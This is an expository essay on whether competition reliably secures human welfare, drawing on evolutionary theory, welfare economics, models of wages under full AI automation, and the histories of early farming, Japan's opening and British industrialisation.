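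Anxiety is similar, except that most of it turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses one unit of an animal's energy, and that failing to run from a predator does as much harm as losing 1,000. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, so nearly all its frights may be false alarms even if its fear is perfectly tuned. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares this to a smoke detector, which people set to go off at burnt toast so that it won't miss a fire. The unpleasantness of a lifetime of false alarms affects selection only insofar as it makes the animal less able to survive or reproduce.

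Satisfaction fades for a related reason. An animal that stayed content forever after one good meal would have no motive to look for the next. People likewise get used to a higher salary or a larger house and start to want more, though they adapt much less completely to some things, such as chronic pain. An animal whose wants had settled would tend to lose out to a rival that still wanted more, which counts directly against Spencer's expectation that wants would settle until they matched circumstances.

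These explanations are plausible, but evolutionary reasons for a feeling are easier to invent than to test. They also do not imply that life is mostly suffering, because selection favoured pleasure in food, friendship and play too. Not all present distress is useful, either. Bostrom describes human nature as being in "evolutionary disequilibrium", since people's dispositions suit past environments and do not maximise how many children they have today. For example, few people try to donate as much sperm or as many eggs as they can. Some anxiety may likewise be left over from dangers that have gone. Still, if a tendency to feel pain and discontent helped people's ancestors to reproduce, their descendants would inherit it whether or not it made anyone's life better.

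### How a link can break

Much of what people enjoy for its own sake was probably useful to their ancestors, and in these cases selection did favour welfare. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation and sport among these activities and asks why anyone should be confident that they will stay adaptive. In his bleak scenario, fitness in some future economy requires only "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", and the people or minds who give up friendship gradually outcompete those who still take time for it.

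An optimist might answer that play and art persist because they are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is reliable evidence of health because only a healthy bird can carry the burden. Wit or musical skill may be similar evidence about a person's mind. If so, play and art would be useful even in a ruthlessly competitive world.

Bostrom accepts that this is possible but gives reasons to doubt that it will last. Many displays evolved because they attract mates, and future minds might reproduce without mating. Evidence that takes less effort to produce may also become available. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and if auditors could inspect a mind directly, it would not need witty conversation to prove its intelligence. Many extravagant displays also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies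 by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

The optimist could still object that even if each link between welfare and success can break, it doesn't follow that all of them can. Several such links may operate at once. Healthy people work better, contented citizens rebel less, and customers avoid sellers who cheat them. If three independent links each had a 20% chance of failing in a given century, the chance that all three would fail in that century would be only 0.8%.

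This is a good reason not to infer disaster from the weakness of any single link, but it gives less security than it seems to. If nobody repairs failed links, the chance that all three have failed after twenty centuries is about 97%. The links may also share a cause. Rivals value good health, loyal citizens and satisfied customers partly because they need people as workers, soldiers and buyers. If that need disappeared, several links could fail together, and the calculation, which assumes that links fail independently, would no longer apply.

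### Foresight and choice

Unlike bacteria, people can foresee a collapse and agree to stop what would cause it. They can also choose a way of life because it is good rather than because it spreads, so selection looks like a poor model of history.

Guive Assadi takes this objection seriously in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, although he argues that competition may decide the long-run future and drive it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He calls this an "evolutionary future." As evidence that people do choose, he notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted a very long time without an obvious advantage.

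He gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. One is that people in rich countries live far above subsistence, so they can get by despite practices that put them at a disadvantage. If fixed resources can yield only limited wealth, income per head must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then use up the surplus. Whether it did would depend on birth rates, which people also partly control.

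The other reason is that technology now changes too fast for selection to make advantageous practices common. If a practice starts at 1% of a population with a 5% advantage in each round, and a new technology removes the advantage after 20 rounds, the practice will have reached only 2.6%. An observer of that society would see people imitating and experimenting, but little sign of selection. If technology eventually stopped changing, small advantages would have time to add up.

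Foresight is also of limited use when people cannot coordinate. A player who understands the prisoner's dilemma perfectly still gains by defecting, unless the players can bind each other or expect to meet again. Anticipation can even speed up competition, through the vicarious selection that Dafoe describes. Assadi adds that choosing the future requires both coordination and knowledge of the long-run consequences of present actions, and he leaves open whether people can acquire enough of that knowledge.

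The objection shows that selection is only one of several causes of social change, and that its influence varies from period to period. This refutes the claim that competition determines everything, but the argument about guarantees does not depend on that claim. If people reach a good future because they foresaw a danger and agreed to avoid it, their foresight and agreement secured the result, and competition alone would not have.

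### Human approval as part of the environment

A subtler objection is that selection, though powerful, depends partly on what people like. Customs, products and institutions compete in an environment made up largely of people, so on this view human approval is one of the main things that makes them fit. People fed and bred the dogs they liked, and a restaurant that disgusts its customers closes.

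Bostrom agrees with much of this. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes all affect what spreads, so they partly define which types are fit. He therefore rejects the idea that a society which protects what it values is helping the weak and unfit. He also bases his remedy on this, proposing that people deliberately adjust these conditions.

Approval therefore does link fitness to human good, but the link has weaknesses. It has an effect only while people control enough money, votes or force to reward what they like. It also rewards what pleases people at the moment of choice, even if it harms them later, which is how cigarettes came to sell so well. And some things that everyone wants go unsupported because each person's contribution is tiny. Bostrom gives the example of a million people who would all like future minds to have lives worth living. Each sees that a personal donation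 would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

Competition can also change what people approve of. If people who dislike leisure have more children or more influence, later generations may approve of a life that earlier ones would have pitied. Assadi counts this among the main routes to an evolutionary future, because by the time a population gained the power to choose, competition would already have altered the values guiding its choice.

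Suppose, however, that people keep both their power and their values, and that the population in the Price example decides to protect its leisurely half. It taxes the busy to support the leisurely, so that both grow by 10% per generation. The covariance is then zero and average welfare stays at 6.5. A neighbouring country with the same two ways of life and no tax starts with the same overall growth, but its growth rises towards 20% as the busy become a larger share of its population. After ten generations the neighbour has about 39% more people, and after twenty it has nearly three times as many. Approval can still counteract selection within a society for as long as its members like, provided that outsiders cannot use their faster growth to gain control over it.

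### Whether anything could meet the demand

Some readers will accept all of this but find it uninteresting, because democracy, central planning, a wise ruler and a world government do not guarantee welfare either. If every alternative to competition fails the same standard, the argument gives no reason to prefer any of them.

This objection fails because "guarantee" here means reliability across likely conditions, not certainty. A bridge can be reliable even though an asteroid could destroy it. But this standard also requires the sceptic to tighten the premise that links "can change", since almost anything can change in some imaginable world. The premise has to mean that the conditions behind the links could change within the range that people may actually face.

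This is a modest claim for several links. Cheaper ways to verify ability, an end to rapid technological change and a fall in the demand for human work are all far less remote possibilities than an asteroid strike on a particular bridge. But how likely each is, and how many links it would cut, are empirical questions that the argument's premises don't settle.

Competition also differs from some of its alternatives in a way that does not depend on how high the standard is. An elected government has at least some reason to respond when its voters are miserable, although it may respond badly. Selection acts on differences in fitness, so it can correct low welfare only if low welfare also makes a way of life spread more slowly. Where misery does not put a competitor at a disadvantage, any correction has to come from outside the competition. This does not make governments better than markets in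 general, since a government can fail its citizens for generations, and a cruel employer can lose workers to competitors when they are free to leave.

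## What market competition does and does not promise

Competition restrains sellers as well as employers. A baker who has to compete for customers cannot charge whatever he likes. Adam Smith built a general argument on cases like these in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that people get their dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because those tradesmen look after their own interests, and that a merchant who seeks only his own gain is often led "by an invisible hand" to serve a purpose he did not intend.

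Market competition works through prices. If bread is scarce in a town, its price rises above the cost of baking it. Baking becomes more profitable, so bakers bake more and new ones open shops, until the extra bread brings the price back down to cost. Nobody has to work out how much bread the town needs. However, the price rises only because customers offer money for bread, and a hungry person without money doesn't affect it.

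### The first welfare theorem

In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and other economists turned Smith's argument into mathematics. Under their first welfare theorem, every Walrasian equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A Walrasian equilibrium is a set of prices at which all consumers buy the best goods they can afford, all firms make as much profit as they can, and supply matches demand in every market. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

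The theorem assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, that people know what they are buying, and that everything they care about has a market, so that a factory must pay for polluting a river, for example. It also assumes that people could always be made a little happier by having more of something. Real markets violate these assumptions to varying degrees, and many objections to free markets are based on these violations. But even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would guarantee little.

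The proof shows why. Suppose some other allocation would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their incomes, or they could have afforded something better than what they chose. So the new goods together cost more than everyone's combined income. But that combined income equals the value of the most valuable output the economy can produce at those prices, so the new allocation is impossible. The proof does not depend on how much Ann or anyone else started with.

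Efficiency therefore rules out waste but little else. If two hungry people share ten loaves, giving five to each is efficient, but so is giving all ten to one of them. According to a second welfare theorem, a government can, under further assumptions, reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Whether the market's outcome is decent or cruel depends heavily on what people start with.

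### An equilibrium in which people starve

Textbook models of competition rarely include starvation, because they assume that everyone could survive without trading. Nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off, so everyone also survives with trade. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, Coles and Hammond (1993) observe that few people in any real economy could live for long on their own. They drop this "survival assumption" and keep the rest of the theory.

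The main example is a farming economy with perfectly competitive markets for food, labour and land. The farmers differ only in how much land they own. Each unit of food takes fixed amounts of land and labour to produce, and anyone who gets less than a minimum amount of food dies.

The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. A village has 100 farmers and 150 acres. One acre and half a year's work produce one ration, which is the food a person needs for a year, so the village can feed everyone and have 50 rations left over. Fifty farmers own three acres of land each, and the other fifty own none.

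If everyone survived, the villagers would offer 200 half-years of work, but the land can use only 150. Competition for jobs pushes the wage down to half a ration per half-year, so a landless farmer who works all year earns exactly one ration. The wage cannot stay lower, because all the landless would starve and the owners would be short of workers. At this wage, 75 people do all the work. The other 25, all landless, find no job and die. Each owner eats 2.5 rations and each surviving landless farmer eats one.

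This outcome is Pareto efficient because every acre is in use and the villagers eat every ration, so feeding one more person means taking food from someone else. Every market also works perfectly, including the labour market, which clears because the surplus workers have died, so the outcome isn't a market failure in the economist's sense.

Now suppose that 80 farmers own the land in equal shares and only 20 are landless. The owners can do all the work themselves, so the wage falls to zero and all 20 landless farmers die. Fewer people die than in the first village, but half of the landless survived there because the owners needed their labour.

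Either village could keep everyone alive. If each farmer had 1.5 acres, each would eat 1.5 rations. In the first village, a tax that took two-thirds of all land rent and shared it equally would give each person one ration, and the owners would still eat two. Coles and Hammond show that a food subsidy funded by taxes on land or wages would save no one. Because land limits the food supply, the price producers receive rises by the full subsidy, the price consumers pay stays the same, and the tax takes back the producers' gain.

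The subsidy result depends on the fixed recipe for growing food, as Coles and Hammond acknowledge. Their model is also static, whereas real famines unfold over months as prices rise and people leave their villages. But the central result, that the first welfare theorem remains true when some people die, also holds in the much more general economy they analyse afterwards.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

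Economists often answer fears about machines with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine and a worker can each spend a day baking or sewing:

| | Loaves per day | Shirts per day | Loaves given up per shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Worker | 2 | 2 | 1 |

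The machine is better at both tasks, but the worker gives up less bread for each shirt. If shirts sell for two loaves each, both she and the machine's owner gain from trade. She can sew two shirts and trade them for four loaves instead of baking two, and the owner gets each shirt for two loaves instead of three.

But the owner will never pay more than three loaves for a shirt, so the worker cannot earn more than six loaves a day. If she needs eight to live, no trade that both would accept can keep her alive. The principle compares what she gets with trade to what she would get without it, regardless of what she needs.

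The same limit applies to wages. If a machine does a day's work for 5 and a person needs 20 a day, a person who is a perfect substitute for the machine cannot earn more than 5. She may still find work at 4, but an employer who paid her 20 would have four times the labour costs of rivals who used machines. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek says that once a machine can do a job, competition drives the wage towards the machine's cost.

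That cost includes what the machine could have earned elsewhere. If machines had more valuable uses, renting one for the day might cost 50, and a person could earn up to 50 for the same work. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, discusses this case through a common comparison between humans and ants. Even a far more capable being might trade with a weak one if its own time had better uses.

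### Wages when machines can do everything

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what this implies. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won’t be Missed*, AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. A worker whose skill machines can replace then earns

wage = *A* × *c*

where *c* is the computing power needed to replicate her work and *A* is the output that a unit of computing power yields elsewhere. If a day of her work takes 10 units to replicate and each unit yields 0.5 elsewhere, she earns 5. If each yields 4, she earns 40. Workers left with tasks that nobody bothers to automate earn even less than this formula gives, because at a higher wage automation would pay. The wage never reaches zero, but nothing in the formula connects it to the cost of living.

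In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computing capacity might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On the higher brain estimate, ten billion people would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that capacity. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several strands of research and also finds that fully automating production would lower labour's share, while sharply raising growth.

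Wages can rise while labour's share of output falls. If output rose from 100 to 10,000 while total wages rose from 60 to 90, labour's share would drop from 60% to 0.9%, but workers would still be 50% better off. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, workers would already have moved there if that raised total output, so they must be earning at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

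This is a strong argument against the idea that machines must make workers poorer, but it resembles the survival assumption and has a similar weakness, because the zone needs land and energy. Suppose a company offers the first village rent worth two rations per acre for data centres. Farming yields one ration per acre, so it cannot match the offer. The village's income doubles from 150 rations to 300, each owner receives six, and the 25 landless farmers who had jobs lose them. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if other resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. The combined total does rise in the village, but all the rent goes to the landowners.

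The result also concerns total wages, so some workers can lose while others gain. In Restrepo's model, the wages of a group of workers drop suddenly if computing power is already plentiful when someone finds a way to automate the last task the group can do.

Before that point, automation can be very good for workers. In Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, machines take over ever more complex tasks, and wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. In one simulation from Korinek's lecture, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then collapse. The exact figure depends on the chosen parameters, but rising wages during partial automation are weak evidence of what wages will be at the end of it.

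In the nearer term, income can shift from workers to owners of capital even without full automation. In standard models, firms can build more machines in the long run, so the return on capital settles at its usual level and all productivity gains go to wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models a shorter period in which capital adjusts slowly. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher than without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, total labour income would be almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the gain would go to owners of capital. Wages would be 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs. The paper gives no probabilities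 for its scenarios and leaves out advances in robotics. It describes the labour-market effects so far as fairly muted.

### Are people like horses?

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that the role of human labour might shrink as the role of horses had after the tractor arrived. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. This was long after the railways arrived, because horses still ploughed fields and hauled goods over short distances. By 1924 the internal combustion engine had cut the number to fewer than two million. Clark notes that all the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

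The analogy shows that a kind of worker can benefit from a century of new machines and then be replaced by the next one. It fails as a forecast for people, because horses owned nothing and could not vote, and their owners decided how many to breed and when to slaughter them. People own their labour, many also own homes or shares, and in a democracy they can tax whoever profits from the machines. But not everyone has all these advantages, and the landless farmers in the village, though free people, fared much as the horses did in the market.

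People may also prefer some things because a person made them, as with live music. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, shows how much even a mild preference could matter. He gives consumers the utility function

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human-made ones. The first bit of *K* is worth ten times as much as the first bit of *L*, and nobody needs *L* to live well. But if *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, the share of spending that goes to human labour rises from 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that their price falls faster than their quantity rises.

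Trammell nevertheless doubts that this would keep labour's share high. People might never tire of some things that machines could supply, such as extra years of life, and governments might always want more weapons than their rivals. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and time spent at a concert can't be spent on machine entertainment that might be far better. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6% of American GDP. Even if that share grew enormously, a few stars might collect most of the money.

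### Living from capital after wages fall

People do not need wages to live well if they have other income. Retired people already live on savings and pensions. Full automation would also make the economy much richer. A person who needs 20 a day, or 7,300 a year, would need a fund of 146,000 if capital earned 5% a year, but only about 24,000 if automation raised the return to 30%. A population that owned a modest amount of capital when wages fell could therefore be far better off than today's workers.

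In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) examine who would own that capital. In the past, building up capital has tended to help people who owned none of it, because machines need workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, hammers become less valuable and hands become more valuable. Once machines can replace the hands too, people without capital lose this benefit, and ownership matters much more.

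Ownership is far from broad today. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% held no shares, and in 2023 the bottom half of households owned about 1% of the publicly traded shares that households held. Poorer families with wealth hold much of it in their homes, which don't help build computers or robots. Workers in poor countries may be in an even worse position, because those countries have mostly caught up by making better use of their labour.

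Owners also have to preserve their capital. Suppose a fund pays 40 a day to one person, who spends it all on living costs. If each couple in the family has two children and nobody marries into money, each heir receives 20 a day after one generation and 10 after two. If those two generations span 60 years, the fund would have to grow by about 2.3% a year to keep each heir's income at 40, which means reinvesting nearly half of a 5% return. A worker who squanders an inheritance can earn a living again, but Trammell and Patel point out that without wages, a family that did so might never recover. They suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. People who save less than others would own a shrinking share of all capital, but they would not become poor as long as their own income held up.

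Property rights also have to last, and competition does not create them. Courts, police and armies enforce them, but can also confiscate property. People could also lose their wealth legally. One critic commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argued that fast technological change would keep creating new kinds of capital that AI systems would understand much better than human investors. If so, the human share of capital might fall towards zero. This seems less certain than the critic suggests, because people could hold broad funds or hire their own AI advisers. But the funds might miss the fastest-growing firms if these stayed private, and the advisers would have to be loyal.

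People without enough capital can only rely on transfers, like the rent tax in the village. Restrepo mentions a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital but worry that investors would move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital after around a decade at a 5% return, but after a year at a 100% return. With returns that high, countries competing for investment would find it hard to tax capital heavily.

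Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel put the share of income from land and other natural resources at only about 5%, too little to keep inequality in check. Keeping people fed would take much less revenue. If output per person grew tenfold and the resource share stayed at 5%, taxing all of that income would raise half of today's output per person. The economics of supporting people after wages fall therefore look quite promising, at least within a rich country, but competition does not ensure that any government will pass the tax.

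### Income without control

Even a generous transfer would not give people the leverage that workers have. Under the village's rent tax the wage is zero, so if a single landless farmer stopped working, nobody else would lose anything. He eats because whoever runs the tax keeps paying him. If all fifty stopped together, the village would lose a third of its harvest, so as a group they would still have some leverage. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the future that Restrepo models, they "would not be missed". People could be richer than ever and still have lost the leverage that striking gives them, which may weaken their influence over the state.

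Trammell and Patel think that democracy could survive this change with some effort, just as people who no longer get fit through work can stay fit by going to the gym. They also suggest that power may come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that the ability to destroy could stay widely spread. The critic replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state facing such threats would have reason to see a large, free population as a danger. The reply is persuasive about violence, but it leaves open whether elections, courts and habit could protect people who have no economic leverage.

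Owning capital gives people somewhat more control than receiving a payment, since an owner can sell it, move it or vote at a shareholders' meeting. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason to keep private property in a fully automated economy. If only income mattered, the state could own all the capital and share the proceeds equally. Its citizens might live very well, but they would have control only if they could still remove the people in charge.

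## Three historical cases: farming, Japan's opening and industrialisation

Competition has pushed whole populations into new ways of living several times. Farmers displaced foragers over thousands of years, American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and factories replaced hand production in nineteenth-century Britain. Few people who lived through these changes had much chance to refuse them. The effects on control and welfare differed greatly between cases, and the first generations often fared much worse than their descendants.

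### Open doors and the pressure to go through them

Dafoe's image of technology as a door that competition forces people through came out of his doctoral work on technological determinism, a family of views that stress how much technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars mostly use the term as an accusation. He wanted to explain long-run patterns that nobody seems to have planned, such as why archaeologists tend to find simpler societies the deeper they dig.

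His full scheme has other levels of selection besides local choice, economic competition and war. Psychology and culture are below economic competition, and the natural environment is above war, since a society could defeat all its neighbours and still exhaust its soil. A way of life can last for a time without meeting the demands of a higher level, as Britain's local power stations did, but only until those demands become pressing.

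Social constructivists, who study how people develop particular technologies, object that technological determinism leaves out the people who make the decisions. Early bicycle makers had competing ideas of what a bicycle should be, and nothing settled the outcome in advance. The essay *technological inevitability* (2008) adds the water mill in the ancient world and Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS, as examples of technologies that never reached full development. Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats determinism as a habit of mind that hinders democratic control. Citizens who believe that a technology will arrive whatever they do have little reason to argue about it.

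Dafoe replies that the two camps look at different scales. He imagines scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones into water. A colleague who has travelled widely tells them that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. They would be wrong to dismiss her just because they cannot see the Moon pulling on any particular ripple. He thinks military competition is similar, because wars are rare in the life of one inventor or town but common over centuries.

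The failed technologies fit this reply fairly well. Betamax lost, but home video spread anyway, and water mills later became common across medieval Europe. Choices and accidents can determine which version of a technology wins and when, even if competition makes some version hard to avoid. However, the theory is hard to test because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the competitive pressure has not arrived yet. The most informative cases are therefore societies that did without something useful and then met rivals who had it.

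### Farming

Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. According to Assadi, growing populations fought over land and the larger farming groups tended to win, so neighbouring foragers had to move, die or start farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming. Jared Diamond has called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity and Stone Age people had no means of choosing together.

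This account is more troubling because early farming seems to have been a less productive way to get food than foraging. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) estimated how much food energy people obtained per hour of work, using archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers with hand tools. Wild foods yielded an average of 1,662 kilocalories an hour and cultivated cereals 1,041, or 63% as much.

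Comparing farming with foraging requires counting all the work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a farmer spends 100 hours growing 200,000 kilocalories of grain to eat, 25 hours growing grain that she keeps as seed or loses to rot and mice, and 75 hours husking and grinding. Her yield is 1,000 kilocalories an hour, half what it would be if only the first 100 hours were counted. Bowles also adjusted for risk. A forager who eats many species can make up for a shortage of one, while a farmer with two crops may lose much of a year's food to one drought. With this adjustment and another for the delay between planting and eating, cereals yielded 58% as much per hour as wild foods.

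These estimates come from recent populations, and the forager figures vary widely. In one statistical test, so large a gap is very unlikely to arise by chance, but in another, which assumes less about how the figures vary and is limited by their small number, the probability is almost 8%. Most of the known biases make farming look better. Recent farmers had metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers, and modern foragers live on poor land because farmers took the rest. Farmland is also scarcer today, which biases the estimates the other way, and Bowles partly corrected for this. The estimates are rough, but they make it hard to argue that farming spread because it saved labour.

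Bowles explains separately why people began to farm and why farming took over. A family that forages full time spends some of its hours on the least rewarding wild foods, and planting a few seeds may be a better use of those hours even if it is no better than foraging on average. The same reasoning is a case against farming full time, since the family would give up its most rewarding wild foods. A few groups probably switched to full-time farming anyway because local conditions suited crops. Settled mothers could raise children more easily than mothers who moved camp, so these groups grew. They also had stores that raiders wanted, which gave them a reason to invest in weapons. Even a very small advantage in growth would have been enough, since a population that grows by 0.1% a year becomes twenty times larger in 3,000 years.

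Skeletons show some of farming's effects on the body. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe, and described impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. The review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that most studies elsewhere also found that height fell, though occasionally it stayed the same or rose slightly. It attributes the fall to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and more infection in settled communities.

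Height is a poor measure of health if the people being compared have different ancestors. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that the genes of European hunter-gatherers predicted much greater height than those of early farmers. Some farmers would therefore have been shorter even with the same childhood conditions. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) accounted for this by comparing the actual height of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the height predicted from their DNA. Relative to that prediction, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers, but this shortfall had nearly gone by the Iron Age.

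Adjusting further for genetic ancestry across the whole genome reduces the height shortfall to 2.82 cm, which is no longer statistically significant. The difference is still in the same direction as in the other studies, but a loss of health is less certain than the raw heights suggest.

Low farming yields may not be the main reason for poor health. Bowles himself pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that people could have become ill from living close to each other and to their animals. Ancient DNA complicates that explanation. Martin Sikora and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had searched for traces of pathogens in 1,313 ancient people from across Eurasia. The earliest diseases of animal origin they found date from about 6,500 years ago, long after farming began in the Near East. DNA cannot reveal every infection, but the timing suggests that the worst animal diseases came with later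 herding rather than the start of farming.

Smaller bodies may also have helped farming spread. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies at the same time as their population grew and the gaps between births shortened. One interpretation is that their bodies diverted energy from growth to reproduction and fighting infection. If so, the same change made farmers smaller and more numerous, and selection favoured it whether or not it made them feel better.

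The claim that foragers lived well needs as much care. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called theirs the "original affluent society" because they seemed to need only moderate work to feed themselves. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* partly supports him, as it found that traditional farmers use more energy each day than foragers, which suggests that farming brought a heavier workload. But Sahlins's estimates left out much of the time that foragers spend preparing food and making tools. In a survey of recent forager groups, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan also found that only about 57% of children lived to fifteen. Researchers still dispute how violent foraging societies were. Skeletons can also mislead about health, because a person has to survive an illness for some time before it marks the bone.

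Farming probably lowered welfare for many early farmers, although nobody can measure how they felt. It certainly reduced the control of foragers who lost their land. Farmers lost some control too, because once their numbers had grown, the land could no longer feed everyone by foraging. However, *Spread of the cycles* notes that some societies did return to foraging. Recovery took six thousand years, which is a long time even if later generations owe cities, writing and medicine to farming.

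### Japan's opening

Dafoe chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, as an example of a society that deliberately resisted the pressures of military competition. Portuguese traders had brought firearms in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In Dafoe's account, the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten the technology. Japan survived this way for about two centuries. Then, in 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships to demand that Japan open its ports.

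The story that Japan gave up the gun draws heavily on a popular 1979 book by Noel Perrin, and specialists have disputed it. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The authorities registered and restricted guns but did not abolish them. Samurai schools kept teaching gunnery, and gunsmiths kept working. One gunsmith, Kunitomo Ikkansai, was building air guns in the early nineteenth century. In 1841, twelve years before Perry arrived, Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western guns and drill to shogunal officials.

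Japan therefore still knew how to make guns, but its weapons technology fell behind. With no major war at home and little threat from abroad, its rulers had no urgent reason to pay for better guns, and good reason to keep guns away from potential rebels. This makes the case weaker evidence that a society can renounce a technology, but it still fits Dafoe's mechanism, because weapons improved slowly while military competition was weak and quickly once it returned. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could let its weapons lag because the sea protected it. A country on the open steppe could not have neglected its army for so long.

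Perry brought four ships, two of them steamers that could move against the wind. The ships were wooden, though Dafoe remembers them as metal. Their guns were far better than those defending the shore. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, Perry answered that he would bring more. He did so in 1854, and Japan signed a treaty that year. Further treaties in 1858 opened more ports, limited the tariffs Japan could charge and exempted foreigners from its courts.

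Foreign pressure explains only part of what followed. Famines, debt and resentful regional lords had already weakened the shogunate, and China responded quite differently to similar pressure from the same powers. Samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū took power in 1868 in the name of the young Meiji emperor. They chose to keep the country independent by remaking it, and within a decade they had replaced the domains with prefectures, introduced compulsory schooling and conscription, and ended the samurai's hereditary incomes. The constructivists are most persuasive here, because foreign warships made the old order very hard to keep but did not determine what would replace it.

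The effect on control differed by group. Japan lost control over its tariffs and did not fully regain it until 1911. The samurai lost their privileges, and some died in a failed rebellion in 1877. Commoners gained the right to choose their occupation and to buy and sell land. But they now owed the state military service and a land tax in cash, and many rioted against both. In the first national election, in 1890, only about 1% of the population could vote.

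Welfare rose slowly. The economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated that opening to trade raised Japan's income by at most 8% to 9% in its first years. Angus Maddison estimated that income per person nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913. Yet life expectancy was about 43 in the 1890s and did not reach 50 until after the Second World War. By then, the state the reformers had built to withstand foreign powers had colonised Korea and Taiwan, invaded China and led about three million of its own people to their deaths. The great rise in ordinary living standards came after the defeat of 1945. An assessment of whether the opening was good for the Japanese would therefore have been different in 1900, 1945 and 1990.

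### Industrialisation

In Britain the pressure came from the market. A mill owner who kept handlooms after his rivals installed power looms had higher costs and lost business to them. Some workers, known as the Luddites, fought back from 1811 by breaking into workshops at night and smashing the machines that threatened their trades. Parliament, which few of them could vote for, sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The number of handloom weavers in cotton fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to about 43,000 by 1850.

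For several decades of Britain's industrialisation, most workers gained little. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Using different measures of prices and unemployment, Charles Feinstein found a similarly long stagnation, whereas Gregory Clark found earlier and larger gains.

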